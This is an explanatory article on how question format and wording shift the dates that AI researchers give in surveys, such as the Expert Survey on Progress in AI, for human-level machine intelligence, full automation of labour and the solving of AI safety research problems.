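# Framing effects in survey questions asking when research problems will be solved

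## How a survey turns beliefs into a date

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by asking for the same thing in a different way. Framing effects matter in surveys that ask experts when something will happen, because the result is often a single year, which readers can easily quote without the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of ways to forecast artificial intelligence (AI), lists framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Surveys use the same kind of question to get dates for solving open research problems, including how to make AI systems safe.

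Ines is an invented researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. In 2026 a survey asks her how likely it is that the central problem of her field will be solved within 10 years, within 20 and within 50. She types 21%, 50% and 92%. (Real respondents prefer rounder numbers, but these make the arithmetic work.) If the survey had instead asked in how many years the chance of a solution will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and she had reported the same beliefs faithfully, she would have typed 6, 20 and 46.

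All six answers lie on one curve, and both sets include the point 50% at 20 years. The curve, Ines's cumulative distribution, has years on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the probability that somebody has solved the problem by each year. It can stay level or rise but never fall, since a problem solved by 2036 is still solved in 2046. In the fixed-years format, the survey specifies a year or a number of years, and the respondent gives the probability that the event has happened by then. In the fixed-probabilities format, the survey specifies a probability, and the respondent gives the year or number of years at which the curve reaches it. If F(t) is the height of the curve t years from now, respondents give F(10), F(20) and F(50) in the fixed-years format, and the values of t at which F(t) equals 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the fixed-probabilities format.

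The 50% date is the year when the curve reaches 50%. For Ines, that is 2046, so she thinks the problem is as likely to be solved before 2046 as it is to be solved later or never. The single year in which she most expects a solution is earlier, around 2038, where the smooth curve through her answers climbs most steeply.

Some people doubt that anyone will ever solve the problem. A researcher who puts the chance of "never" at 60% has a probability curve that levels off at 40%, so no 50% date exists. That researcher can still answer every fixed-years question, but in the fixed-probabilities format the only accurate answer to the 50% question is "never". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large survey of AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) recorded answers like "never" and "infinity" as 100,000,000 years, and they report that the size of this stand-in made no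 difference to their analysis. It is harder to know how many doubters entered a large number, such as 200, because the form seemed to require a number.

### From three answers to a published year

Ines gave the survey three points, but analysts need a whole curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives several reasons for filling in the rest. Analysts may want the probability for a year the survey didn't ask about. A horizon such as "within 10 years" also refers to different years in different surveys, 2026 in a survey from 2016 and 2033 in one from 2023. And to combine answers given as probabilities with answers given as years, analysts have to turn both into curves first.

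Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and its probability density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). The fitting procedure searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the respondent's three probabilities and the distribution's cumulative probabilities at the same times. Ines's answers match, up to rounding, the gamma distribution with k = 2 and θ = 11.9 years.

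Tomas and Ruth are two more invented respondents. Tomas is more optimistic than Ines and answers in the same fixed-probabilities format. Ruth answers in the fixed-years format. She gives the problem a 10% chance of being solved in each decade that begins with it still unsolved, so her answers are 10% within 10 years, 19% within 20 years and 41% within 50 years.

| Respondent | Answers | 50% date on the fitted curve | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
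|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10% at 6 years, 50% at 20, 90% at 46 | 20 years | 21% | 50% | 92% |
| Tomas | 10% at 3 years, 50% at 10, 90% at 23 | 10 years | 50% | 85% | over 99% |
| Ruth | 10% within 10 years, 19% within 20, 41% within 50 | 66 years | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| Average of the three curves | | 19 years | 27% | 51% | 78% |

The bottom row shows the average of the three probabilities for each year. This averaged curve crosses 50% a little after 19 years, so the published date would be 2045, which nobody in the example gave as their answer. Averaging the three 50% dates instead would give 32 years, or 2058, because Ruth's 66 years raise the mean. One sceptic can lower an average of probabilities only so far, because probabilities cannot go below zero, but can raise an average of years without limit. Adamczewski notes that a plain mean of years in the real data would push any event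 practically to infinity.

Ruth's row also shows how much a date can depend on the fitted curve rather than on the person's answers. She never named a 50% date. The figure of 66 years assumes that her 10% a decade continues beyond the last year in the question. Another researcher might give the same three numbers but believe that a problem still open after 50 years will never be solved. That researcher has no 50% date, yet the fitting procedure would still produce 66 years, because every gamma curve rises towards 100%. In this example, using the other researcher's actual belief in place of Ruth's wouldn't change the published 50% date, because the averaged curve crosses 50% long before the two beliefs diverge. But the average reaches 90% after roughly 115 years with Ruth's belief, whereas with the other researcher's it levels off at about 80% and never reaches 90%.

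The fit can be poor even within the range the questions cover. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but not always a third. Adamczewski found that when it can't match all three, the procedure tends to match two and miss the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Respondents never saw the curves, so they could not object. Adamczewski refitted the data with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the averages hardly changed. The gamma curve therefore represents some individuals' beliefs poorly but is probably not a large source of error in the published date.

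### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Most of the evidence on how question format affects predicted dates for AI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. That round took place in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio.

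The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues. They drew on two venues in the first two rounds and have used six since 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation keeps the topic vague so that strong views on AI risk have less influence on who takes part, and the organisers pay respondents. About 15% of those who received the invitation answered in 2023, and about 10% in the 2024 round. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

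For questions about dates, the survey randomly assigns half of the respondents to the fixed-years format and half to the fixed-probabilities format. Each person keeps the same format throughout to avoid confusion. The fixed-probabilities format uses 10%, 50% and 90%, and the fixed-years format normally uses 10, 20 and 50 years. One question uses 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early round, which the organisers kept so that the rounds stay comparable.

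### When two questions give two dates

Suppose one survey estimates that a problem will be solved in 2045 and another estimates 2058. Framing might explain the gap, but two more ordinary explanations should be considered first.

Two survey questions may differ in meaning. A consistent person should give a later date for when researchers will be able to explain everything an AI model does than for when they will be able to explain any single decision it makes. Small differences in wording can also change the meaning. ESPAI tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a survey that asked when companies would use a technique should get later answers. Sometimes it is unclear whether the meaning differs. ESPAI asks about machines that can do every task and, separately, about machines that can do every occupation. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues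 count the gap between those dates as a framing effect only insofar as both questions refer to the same event.

Two surveys may also produce different dates because different people answered them. A questionnaire given out at an interpretability workshop will reach people who chose that field, perhaps because they thought the problem was tractable, while one sent to AI researchers in general will reach many who chose other fields. Even with a single mailing list, the people who reply differ from those who don't. AI Impacts found that women took part in the 2023 round of its survey at about two-thirds of the overall rate.

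To show a framing effect, an experiment must randomly assign respondents to logically equivalent versions of a question. Versions are logically equivalent if, for anyone with settled beliefs, the answer to one determines the answer to the other. The two answer formats meet this condition because respondents give points on the same cumulative distribution in both.

The two formats can be compared without fitting curves. With 500 people in each group, we can count those in the fixed-years group who give at least a 50% chance within 20 years, and those in the fixed-probabilities group who put the 50% point at 20 years or sooner. Both counts cover people who think the chance reaches 50% within 20 years, so they should agree apart from random variation. Someone who answers "never" is in neither count. If the counts were 250 and 350, the gap would be 20 percentage points, while random variation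 alone would rarely produce a gap of more than six. A gap that large is a framing effect, and the choice of gamma curve could not have caused it.

Random assignment also solves most of the problem of nonresponse. People who decline ESPAI do so before they can know which format they would get, so their absence may shift both dates but should not create a gap between the formats. A gap could still arise later if one format made more people quit or make errors. AI Impacts reports that 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the final page, and that even the most-skipped of the ordinary questions got answers from 90% of those who saw it, which leaves little room for differences in dropout. Errors are harder to rule out. Grace and colleagues removed answers in which the probability of an event fell as the years went on, a mistake that 196 participants made. If such mistakes were more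 common in one format, the groups would no longer be quite alike.

Because each person sees only one format, the test detects the effect in groups and cannot show what Ines would have typed in the other format. It also doesn't show which format leads to more accurate answers.

### Dates for solving research problems

Three problems in AI safety are natural subjects for such questions. The first is interpretability, research on explaining what happens inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs. One ESPAI question, on whether users will be able to know a system's "true reasons" for a choice, comes close to a target for the field. "True reasons" means a correct account of how the system made the choice, in terms people can understand.

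Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check themselves. For example, a programmer can read a page of AI-written code, but not a million lines overnight. One approach is to have other AI systems look for faults in the code and show them to the programmer.

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. ESPAI introduces it with computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Researchers disagree about what would count as solving alignment.

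A solution date is useful to a funder or laboratory because it can be compared with a date for advanced AI. Portfolio says that the date at which AI arrives determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. Some of the dates given for advanced AI are now very near. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long AI research and development projects by mid-2028. A laboratory that expects the solution first has time for slow, fundamental work. If it expects advanced AI first, it has more reason to back partial methods that would help without a full solution. If the two dates are ten years apart, a ten-year framing effect in one of them can erase the difference.

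Comparing two single years is less precise than it looks. Ines's 50% date is 20 years away, but her curve gives a 21% chance of a solution within 10 years, so a laboratory that expects advanced AI in 10 years should not conclude from her date that a solution will come too late. The two dates may also be linked, because AI systems that automate research might bring the solution forward.

ESPAI has not tested the answer formats on these problems. In 2023 it used both formats only for questions about tasks, occupations and human-level performance in general. It asked how important and how hard the alignment problem is and how valuable it is to work on it today, and its "true reasons" question specified a single year, 2028. None of these questions gives a date by which a solution is 50% likely, so an estimate of how far the format would shift such a date has to start from the formats' effect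 on dates for machine capabilities.

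## Asking AI researchers for a probability or for a year

Between 2016 and 2023, four surveys randomly assigned AI researchers to give either probabilities for set years (the fixed-years format) or years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format). In all four, the fixed-years format produced later dates. The most-studied question is when AI will reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Although HLMI is a capability rather than the solution to a research problem, respondents face a similar difficulty in predicting either, because neither has happened before and the date depends on research that nobody has done yet.

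### The surveys from 2016 to 2022

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first round of ESPAI in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They noticed a difference between the formats in pilot studies, for which they give no figures, and then found one in every survey question that asked for a prediction. Those questions covered HLMI, the automation of jobs and 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and winning at poker. Only 24 to 52 people answered each milestone question, with as few as a dozen in each format, so a difference on any one milestone could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a difference in the same direction across many questions.

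For HLMI, which about 260 people answered, the paper allows an estimate of the size. Grace and colleagues took the 50% date from each person's fitted curve and ran a regression on its logarithm, with the answer format, gender, citations, seniority and region of undergraduate study as predictors. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34. With natural logarithms, this multiplies the number of years by e^−0.34, or 0.71, so people in the fixed-probabilities format gave 50% dates about 29% closer than comparable people in the fixed-years format. (The logarithms must be natural, because the intercept of 3.65 then stands for a sensible 38 years. In base 10 it would stand for more than 4,000.)

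The standard error was 0.17, so the 95% interval runs from about 1% to about 49% closer, and the p-value was 0.044. On its own, the 2016 result is weak evidence that the effect exists and gives very little indication of its size. Region mattered more in the same regression, where having studied in North America rather than Asia multiplied the number of years by about 2.9.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019, with a second wave in March 2020 to fix a technical error. The researchers contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and analysed 289 forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. Their definition was looser than ESPAI's, requiring machines to outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than at every task. Respondents gave probabilities for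 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in one format and the years matching probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% in the other.

In a regression that included personal background and features of the survey, the format was the only significant predictor of a person's 50% date. The fixed-probabilities group gave dates 57% closer. This effect is much larger than in 2016, but 214 of the 524 respondents gave no forecasts. If doubters skipped the question more often in one format than in the other, the two groups would no longer have been comparable. Few people skipped questions in ESPAI's 2023 round, so it is less exposed to this problem.

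Zhang and colleagues also went back to people who had taken part in 2016. That could have shown how one person answers in each format, but the 49 people in the analysis had the same format both times. Their answers show how opinions changed over three years and cannot show what a change of format would have done. (For these people, the fixed years were 10, 20 and 40, which Zhang and colleagues give as the years from 2016. The 2016 paper lists 10, 25 and 50.)

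ESPAI returned in 2022, when 461 people answered the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years format again produced systematically later predictions.

### The raw answers from 2023

The 2023 round offers the best evidence, because 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and the raw answers are public. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that both groups read the same definition and the same instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The fixed-years format of the HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50. The fixed-probabilities format also described 10% as a small chance, 50% as an even chance and 90% as a high chance.

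On the averaged curves, the fixed-probabilities group reached 50% after 17 years (2040) and the fixed-years group after 34 (2057). This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The fixed-years dates were about 1.4 times as far away as the fixed-probabilities dates in 2016, 2.3 times in 2019 and 2.0 times in 2023. These figures don't establish that the gap grew, because the interval around the 2016 estimate extends almost to 2, the 2019 survey used a different definition, and the 2023 figure compares averaged curves, while the other two come from regressions on individuals.

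Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers, which, unlike the averaged curves, do not depend on fitting. The table gives the median answer for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The brackets show the 15th and 85th percentiles, so 70% of answers lie within each range.

| What the question specified | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
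|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years (2 to 20) | 40 years (10 to 100) |
| 50% chance | 20 years (7 to 50) | 70 years (20 to 200) |
| 90% chance | 50 years (15 to 100) | 100 years (35 to 500) |
| 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| 40 years for HLMI, 50 for FAOL | 50% (10% to 95%) | 10% (0% to 60%) |

We can compare these medians directly, even though some are years and others are probabilities. If a group's median 50% date is 20 years away, the same people's median probability for 20 years should be 50%. Adamczewski makes the same point about whole curves, which come out the same whether we take the median of the years or of the probabilities.

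For HLMI, the fixed-probabilities group gives a 50% chance after 20 years, while the fixed-years group gives 30% and reaches 50% only after 40 years. The time to a 10% chance also doubles, from 5 years to 10. The 90% point must shift too, but the fixed-years answers don't show where, because that group's median was still 50% in the last year the question asked about.

The gap appears among both optimists and sceptics. The most optimistic 15% in the fixed-probabilities format put the 50% date at 7 years or sooner, compared with 10 years in the fixed-years format. The most sceptical 15% in the fixed-probabilities format thought the chance would take 20 years or more to reach just 10%, compared with 40 years in the fixed-years format.

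The neat doubling should not be taken too literally, because people like to answer with round numbers such as 10%, 50% and 20 years, so medians tend to land on these numbers and jump from one to the next. The means of the fixed-years answers vary more smoothly. They are 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6% for 10, 20 and 40 years, and a straight line between the last two crosses 50% at about 35 years, close to the 34 years from the fitted curves.

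### An effect without a fixed size

The fixed-years format does not always double the dates, so analysts cannot simply convert from one format to the other. Respondents gave much later dates for every occupation than for every task in both formats, but among the 774 people who answered about FAOL, the two groups nearly agreed on when it has a 10% chance. The fixed-probabilities group put this at 40 years and the fixed-years group at 50, a ratio of 1.25 rather than 2.

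The two formats' answers differ more at higher probabilities. The fixed-years group gave a 10% chance after 50 years. The fixed-probabilities group's median answers were 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance, and a straight line between those two points gives 23% at 50 years. The pattern is clearer among the most optimistic 15%. They give 10% after 10 years in both formats. In the fixed-probabilities format they reach 50% after 20 years, but in the fixed-years format they give 30% after 20 years and 60% after 50, which puts the 50% point somewhere near 40 years.

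This pattern doesn't hold for HLMI, where the ratio is 2 at both the 10% and 50% points. The gap varies with the event and the part of the curve, so no fixed number of years or fixed ratio describes it.

The gap is also large for a much more specific question than HLMI. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents forecast when four occupations, including retail salesperson, would be fully automated. For retail salespeople, the median answer in the fixed-years format was a 50% chance within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, at least 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% within 20 years.

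In the fixed-years group, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 90%, so at least a quarter of the group answered 30% or less and at most three-quarters answered 50% or more. The gap between the two groups is therefore at least 10 percentage points and could be as large as 35. If the 774 people were split evenly between the formats, random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points. The median fixed-years answer for 50 years was 90%. Adamczewski describes 50 years as much later than even the 85th percentile for a 90% chance in the other format.

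Retail work is familiar, and most respondents expected machines to be able to do it within a few decades, so it is hard to explain the gap by how strange it is to be asked about every task or every occupation.

### A test on another subject

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would exist that has subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Their survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), used both formats for this question, which is not about AI capabilities. Some respondents gave the chances that such a system existed already, would exist by 2034, and would exist by 2100. Others gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

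| What the question specified | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, compared the 50% dates in the two formats, and found no significant difference (p = 0.882). This is the one clear exception to the pattern in the surveys of AI researchers, although the size of the test statistic implies that the test pooled the researchers with the public.

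The raw medians show how the two formats could agree at 50% and still differ elsewhere. The fixed-years question included no year between 2034 and 2100, so the answers don't show when that group's median passed 50%. A curve that reaches 50% in 2050 and 70% in 2100 would fit both the fixed-years answers and the other group's 50% date. In the near term, the fixed-years answers are, if anything, slightly earlier. A straight line from 1% in 2024 to 25% in 2034 reaches 10% in about 2028, two years before the fixed-probabilities date. By 2100, however, the fixed-probabilities group is at 90% and the fixed-years group at 70%. The fixed-probabilities format also gave the higher probabilities in ESPAI.

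The gap in 2100 likely arose because respondents could not answer "never" in the fixed-probabilities format. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the dates earlier and less reliable. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. For a person with that belief, the chance never reaches 90%, yet the public's median answer for the 90% point was 2075. At least half of the public seem to hold beliefs that they could not express at that point. Researchers were less doubtful, with a median of 10% for "never", but their mean was 29%.

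Respondents also guessed what others would say. Their guesses tended to be earlier than the real medians, but in the fixed-probabilities format both researchers and the public guessed accurately about their own group. Because these guesses were about other people's opinions, the exception does not show that either format changed anyone's own forecast. The medians in the table include only respondents' own forecasts.

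### What could produce the gap

The two formats differ in the order of the numbers, the points they cover on the curve, and the numbers they show respondents. Analysts also usually need to fit a curve before they can compare the answers. Only some of these factors could create a gap between the formats among people with settled beliefs.

A consistent person's answers all lie on one curve, so asking about different points cannot by itself make them conflict. The choice of points matters when the answers stop short of the date analysts want to publish. For FAOL, the median fixed-years answers were 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 years fits them almost perfectly and reaches 50% after about 158 years, more than a century beyond the last year in the question. The fixed-probabilities group's median was 70 years, far below 158, but most of the longer figure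 comes from the shape of the gamma curve, as it did for Ruth, the invented sceptic.

For HLMI, the fitted curve cannot be the main cause of the gap, because the gap also appears in the raw medians. Adamczewski's finding that other families of curves barely change the averages supports this, though he tested the combined forecasts and not the gap between formats. Curve fitting could distort the regressions from 2016 and 2019 more, because they use a 50% date for every individual. In the 2023 data, up to half of the fixed-years group gave HLMI less than a 50% chance within 40 years. If the earlier surveys were similar, the fitting procedure had to extrapolate the 50% dates of many people in that group, while people in the other group gave theirs directly.

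#### Mistakes and missing answers

Some respondents may have misread the fixed-years question. Ines, the invented interpretability researcher, should answer 21%, 50% and 92% for a solution within 10, 20 and 50 years. If she thought the survey wanted the chance of a solution in each separate period, she would enter 21%, 29% and 42%, the amounts by which her curve rises in the first 10 years, the next 10 and the last 30. The data cleaning removed only answers that went down, so it would not remove hers, and her fitted 50% date would be far too late.

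Grace and colleagues seem to have had this mistake in mind. They also removed a person's fixed-years answers wherever the three numbers added up to 100%, if that person had given falling probabilities on any question, and seven people had given such answers. The retail question suggests that the mistake was not common enough to explain the gap. The gap for retail was large, but the median answers were 50% for 20 years and 90% for 50 years, and more than a quarter of the group gave 100% for 50 years, so the typical respondent cannot have been dividing a single 100% between the periods.

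Some people given the fixed-probabilities format made a different mistake, typing a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years. The organisers corrected these answers by subtracting 2023. Any they missed would have made the fixed-probabilities dates later and so narrowed the gap.

People who doubt that something will ever happen are a more serious concern, as the survey on subjective experience showed. In ESPAI, hardly anyone given the fixed-probabilities format wrote "never". An answer of 100,000,000 years stood in for "never", and the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 457,000 years. Even if the "never" answers accounted for that whole mean, they came from less than 0.5% of the group. For a 90% chance of FAOL, the same calculation gives about 1%.

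Other doubters may have typed a large number instead of "never", which would pull an averaged curve towards earlier dates. But it would not affect the median 50% date for HLMI, because 100 years, like "never", is later than 20 years. It could explain that part of the gap only if many people who thought HLMI would never become likely had typed numbers below 20, which seems unlikely.

Doubters might also have skipped the question. In 2023, the most-skipped question in the survey was the fixed-probabilities question about when machines could fully replace AI researchers. Just under 10% of those who saw it left it blank, compared with 4% for the average question. If all of them were doubters, the true median would be at about the 56th percentile of the answers received. That would make the median somewhat later, but the assumption is extreme.

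#### The numbers on the form

Respondents give probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years in the fixed-years format, and years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% in the fixed-probabilities format. The choice of format should not matter to someone who has a complete probability curve in mind, but few people do. Someone with only a vague sense that high-level machine intelligence is "a few decades off" has to construct an answer on the spot, using the numbers on the form.

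The two question forms differ in both the printed numbers and the kind of answer requested, so the surveys cannot show which difference causes the gap. It might come from seeing 90% on the page, from having to produce a probability instead of a year, or from both. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities in laboratory experiments. The gap for HLMI is nevertheless too large, and too visible in the raw answers, to be mainly a product of the analysis.

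### Choosing between the two dates

None of this shows whether 17 or 34 years is the better forecast. In 2016, Grace and colleagues noted that earlier research on forecasting had found differences between the formats but offered "no clear guidance" on which is more accurate. Grace and colleagues still did not know after the 2023 round. They treat the gap as a reason to trust the forecasts less, since answers that change so much with an apparently unimportant detail are unlikely to be accurate.

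The organisers give the two formats equal weight. Their combined HLMI forecast for 2023 is a 50% chance by 2047, between the separate results of 2040 and 2057. An equal split is reasonable because there is no evidence in favour of either format, but a different weighting could move the published date by up to ten years. Combining the formats also makes researchers appear to disagree more than they would within a single format. Adamczewski acknowledges that part of the range in the pooled answers comes from the framing, and that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. He still favours combining the answers because he thinks useful results require it.

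Changes over time are easier to interpret, provided the format stays the same. When Grace and colleagues tested whether expectations about HLMI had changed between 2022 and 2023, they compared only people in the fixed-probabilities format and found a clear shift towards earlier dates (p = 0.0001). Comparisons between different surveys are riskier. According to the 2016 paper, other recent surveys about HLMI had used the fixed-probabilities format. ESPAI's combined date would look later than theirs even if researchers' opinions had not changed, because half of its respondents had answered in the fixed-years format.

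## Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the answer format moved the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 17 years. Another question in that round was about machines outperforming people at every occupation instead of every task, and its 50% date was 69 years later than HLMI's. If the two questions describe the same milestone, the wording affected the date far more than the format did.

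HLMI requires machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. The other milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), requires the same "for any occupation". Both definitions include instructions to ignore any part of the work where being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a jury member, and to think of feasibility, not adoption.

| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years | Years until HLMI | Years until FAOL | Ratio |
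|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 45 | 122 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 18 | 74 | 4.1 |

The figures for the latest round come from Portfolio. Sources differ slightly on two of the other figures, but not enough to change the pattern. In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues put FAOL 122 years away, in 2138, but their 2025 journal paper gives 2136 for the same round. For HLMI in the 2022 round, Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060.

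### A smaller gap but a larger ratio

The gap has shrunk from 104 years to 56 since 2022, which might suggest that researchers' answers to the two questions are converging. Measured as a ratio, they are not. In 2016 FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI, and by the latest round it was about four times as far away. (Counting from 2025, since the round took place in December, would make it 4.3.)

Between 2022 and the latest round, the time until HLMI fell from 38 years to 18 and the time until FAOL fell from 142 to 74. Because both roughly halved, the gap between them also roughly halved, while their ratio stayed about the same. Most of the rise in the ratio came between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date hardly moved and the FAOL date moved 26 years further into the future.

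That earlier move may be partly noise. Far fewer people answer about FAOL than about HLMI, and the 2022 round was small, so its FAOL date probably rests on about 200 people. The date also depends heavily on how the fitted curves extend beyond the last year in the question. The two questions therefore give very different impressions of how opinion changed after the release of ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast of human-level performance moved 13 years closer on the HLMI question and 48 years closer on the FAOL question.

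The gap also appears without curve fitting. In Adamczewski's table of raw medians from the 2023 fixed-probabilities format, HLMI and FAOL were 50 years apart at the 50% point and 35 years apart at the 10% point. The averaged curves reach 10% only 10 years apart, in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, because a minority of respondents who expect FAOL soon can raise the average to 10% on their own.

The gap also appeared among respondents educated in different parts of the world. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74 and 169. The two groups disagreed strongly about both dates, but each put FAOL more than 70 years after HLMI.

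### Why the order of the dates is surprising

A surgeon reads scans, decides whether to operate, makes incisions, directs the surgical team and talks to the patient afterwards. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do each of these. They can also decide what to do next and coordinate the work, since that is a task too. Machines that have reached HLMI could therefore do the surgeon's whole job, and the same argument applies to any other occupation. The wording of FAOL even uses "the task" to mean an occupation.

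On this reading, HLMI implies FAOL, so FAOL cannot come later. It could come earlier, because some difficult tasks belong to no occupation and so count only towards HLMI. A consistent respondent should therefore give FAOL at least as high a chance as HLMI by any given year. But in 2023 the median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that HLMI seems to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. They say they do not know what accounts for the gap, though they allow that respondents may see less of a connection. Someone who thinks of a task as a short, well-defined piece of work could sensibly expect machines to master all tasks long before they can do every job.

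### What random assignment can and cannot show

AI Impacts explains that respondents randomly receive one of the questions at each stage of the survey, and reports on its 2023 results page that it asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL. The people who answered about FAOL were therefore not more sceptical to begin with. About twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL. The question was also assigned independently of the answer format, so about half of each group answered in each format, and the formats cannot explain why one group's dates are later.

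Random assignment therefore shows that something in the FAOL block of questions leads people to give later dates, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the two blocks differ in more than the choice between "task" and "occupation".

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question is also the only one of the two that follows a series of questions about particular occupations. Respondents first forecast when machines will be able to take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast when that will happen.

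AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical from round to round to measure changes over time. As a result, each new round repeats the same combination of differences. Four rounds make it very unlikely that the gap is due to chance, but they provide little more evidence about its cause than one round did.

### The proviso about science

If respondents expect a war, a pandemic or some other disaster to set science back, they should give later dates for FAOL, because only the HLMI question instructs them to ignore that possibility. If this proviso explains the gap, adding it to the FAOL question or removing it from the HLMI question should close the gap.

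The disasters would have to be almost certain. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, that a major disruption in the next 20 years would keep it from happening in that period, and that the medians describe one person's beliefs. That person gives the event a 30% chance within 20 years if science continues undisturbed, and a 2% chance overall. The chance of 20 undisturbed years must then be 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%, so the chance of a major disruption is about 93%.

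Few researchers are likely to believe this. The 2023 survey did not ask for the chance of such a disruption, but the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. The people who made the FAOL forecasts also made forecasts for retail salespeople, again without the proviso. Their median answer in the fixed-years format was an even chance within 20 years. Someone who was nearly sure that science would collapse could give that answer only if they expected machines to master retail sales first.

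The explanation also requires respondents to notice a missing instruction, but the people who answered about FAOL never saw the HLMI question, so they had nothing to compare theirs with. The proviso could account for a few years of the gap, but hardly for decades.

### The occupations that respondents consider first

The questions about particular occupations could make FAOL forecasts later in several ways, and the simplest involves no error. Suppose a respondent names plumbing as an occupation that will be automated late and gives it a 50% chance of becoming automatable within 60 years. Since all occupations include plumbing, a respondent who wants to be consistent can't then give an earlier 50% date for all occupations. Respondents asked about HLMI have no such minimum.

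If consistency is the main cause, few people should date FAOL earlier than the late occupation they named, and many should give the same date or one only a little later. Anchoring, in which a number someone has just given pulls their next answer towards it, would also bring the two dates close together. But it would make a much later date for FAOL less likely, while consistency would allow one. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so anyone can compare each person's two dates. Close dates would fit both causes, but they could also arise because both answers reflect the person's general view of how fast AI will progress.

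The questions may also change what people think about. "Every task" can bring to mind an average task, while "all occupations" brings to mind the hardest case if people have just been asked to name one of the last occupations to be automated. If so, people should also give later dates for HLMI after naming a task that machines will master late. Naming the hard case should be enough, even if nobody asks for its date.

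Thinking of the hardest case is the correct way to answer both questions, since one exception is enough to delay either milestone. Suppose that each of ten occupations has a 90% chance of becoming automatable within 50 years. If the ten were independent, the chance for all of them would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. They are not independent, because one advance in AI could make several automatable, so the true figure would lie between 35% and 90%. The effect is stronger for tasks, which are far more numerous. If the gap arises mainly because respondents looked for exceptions more often when asked about FAOL, the FAOL date may be the more carefully considered, and the HLMI date may be too early. The same problem arises for any research goal that has to cover every case, as some alignment goals do.

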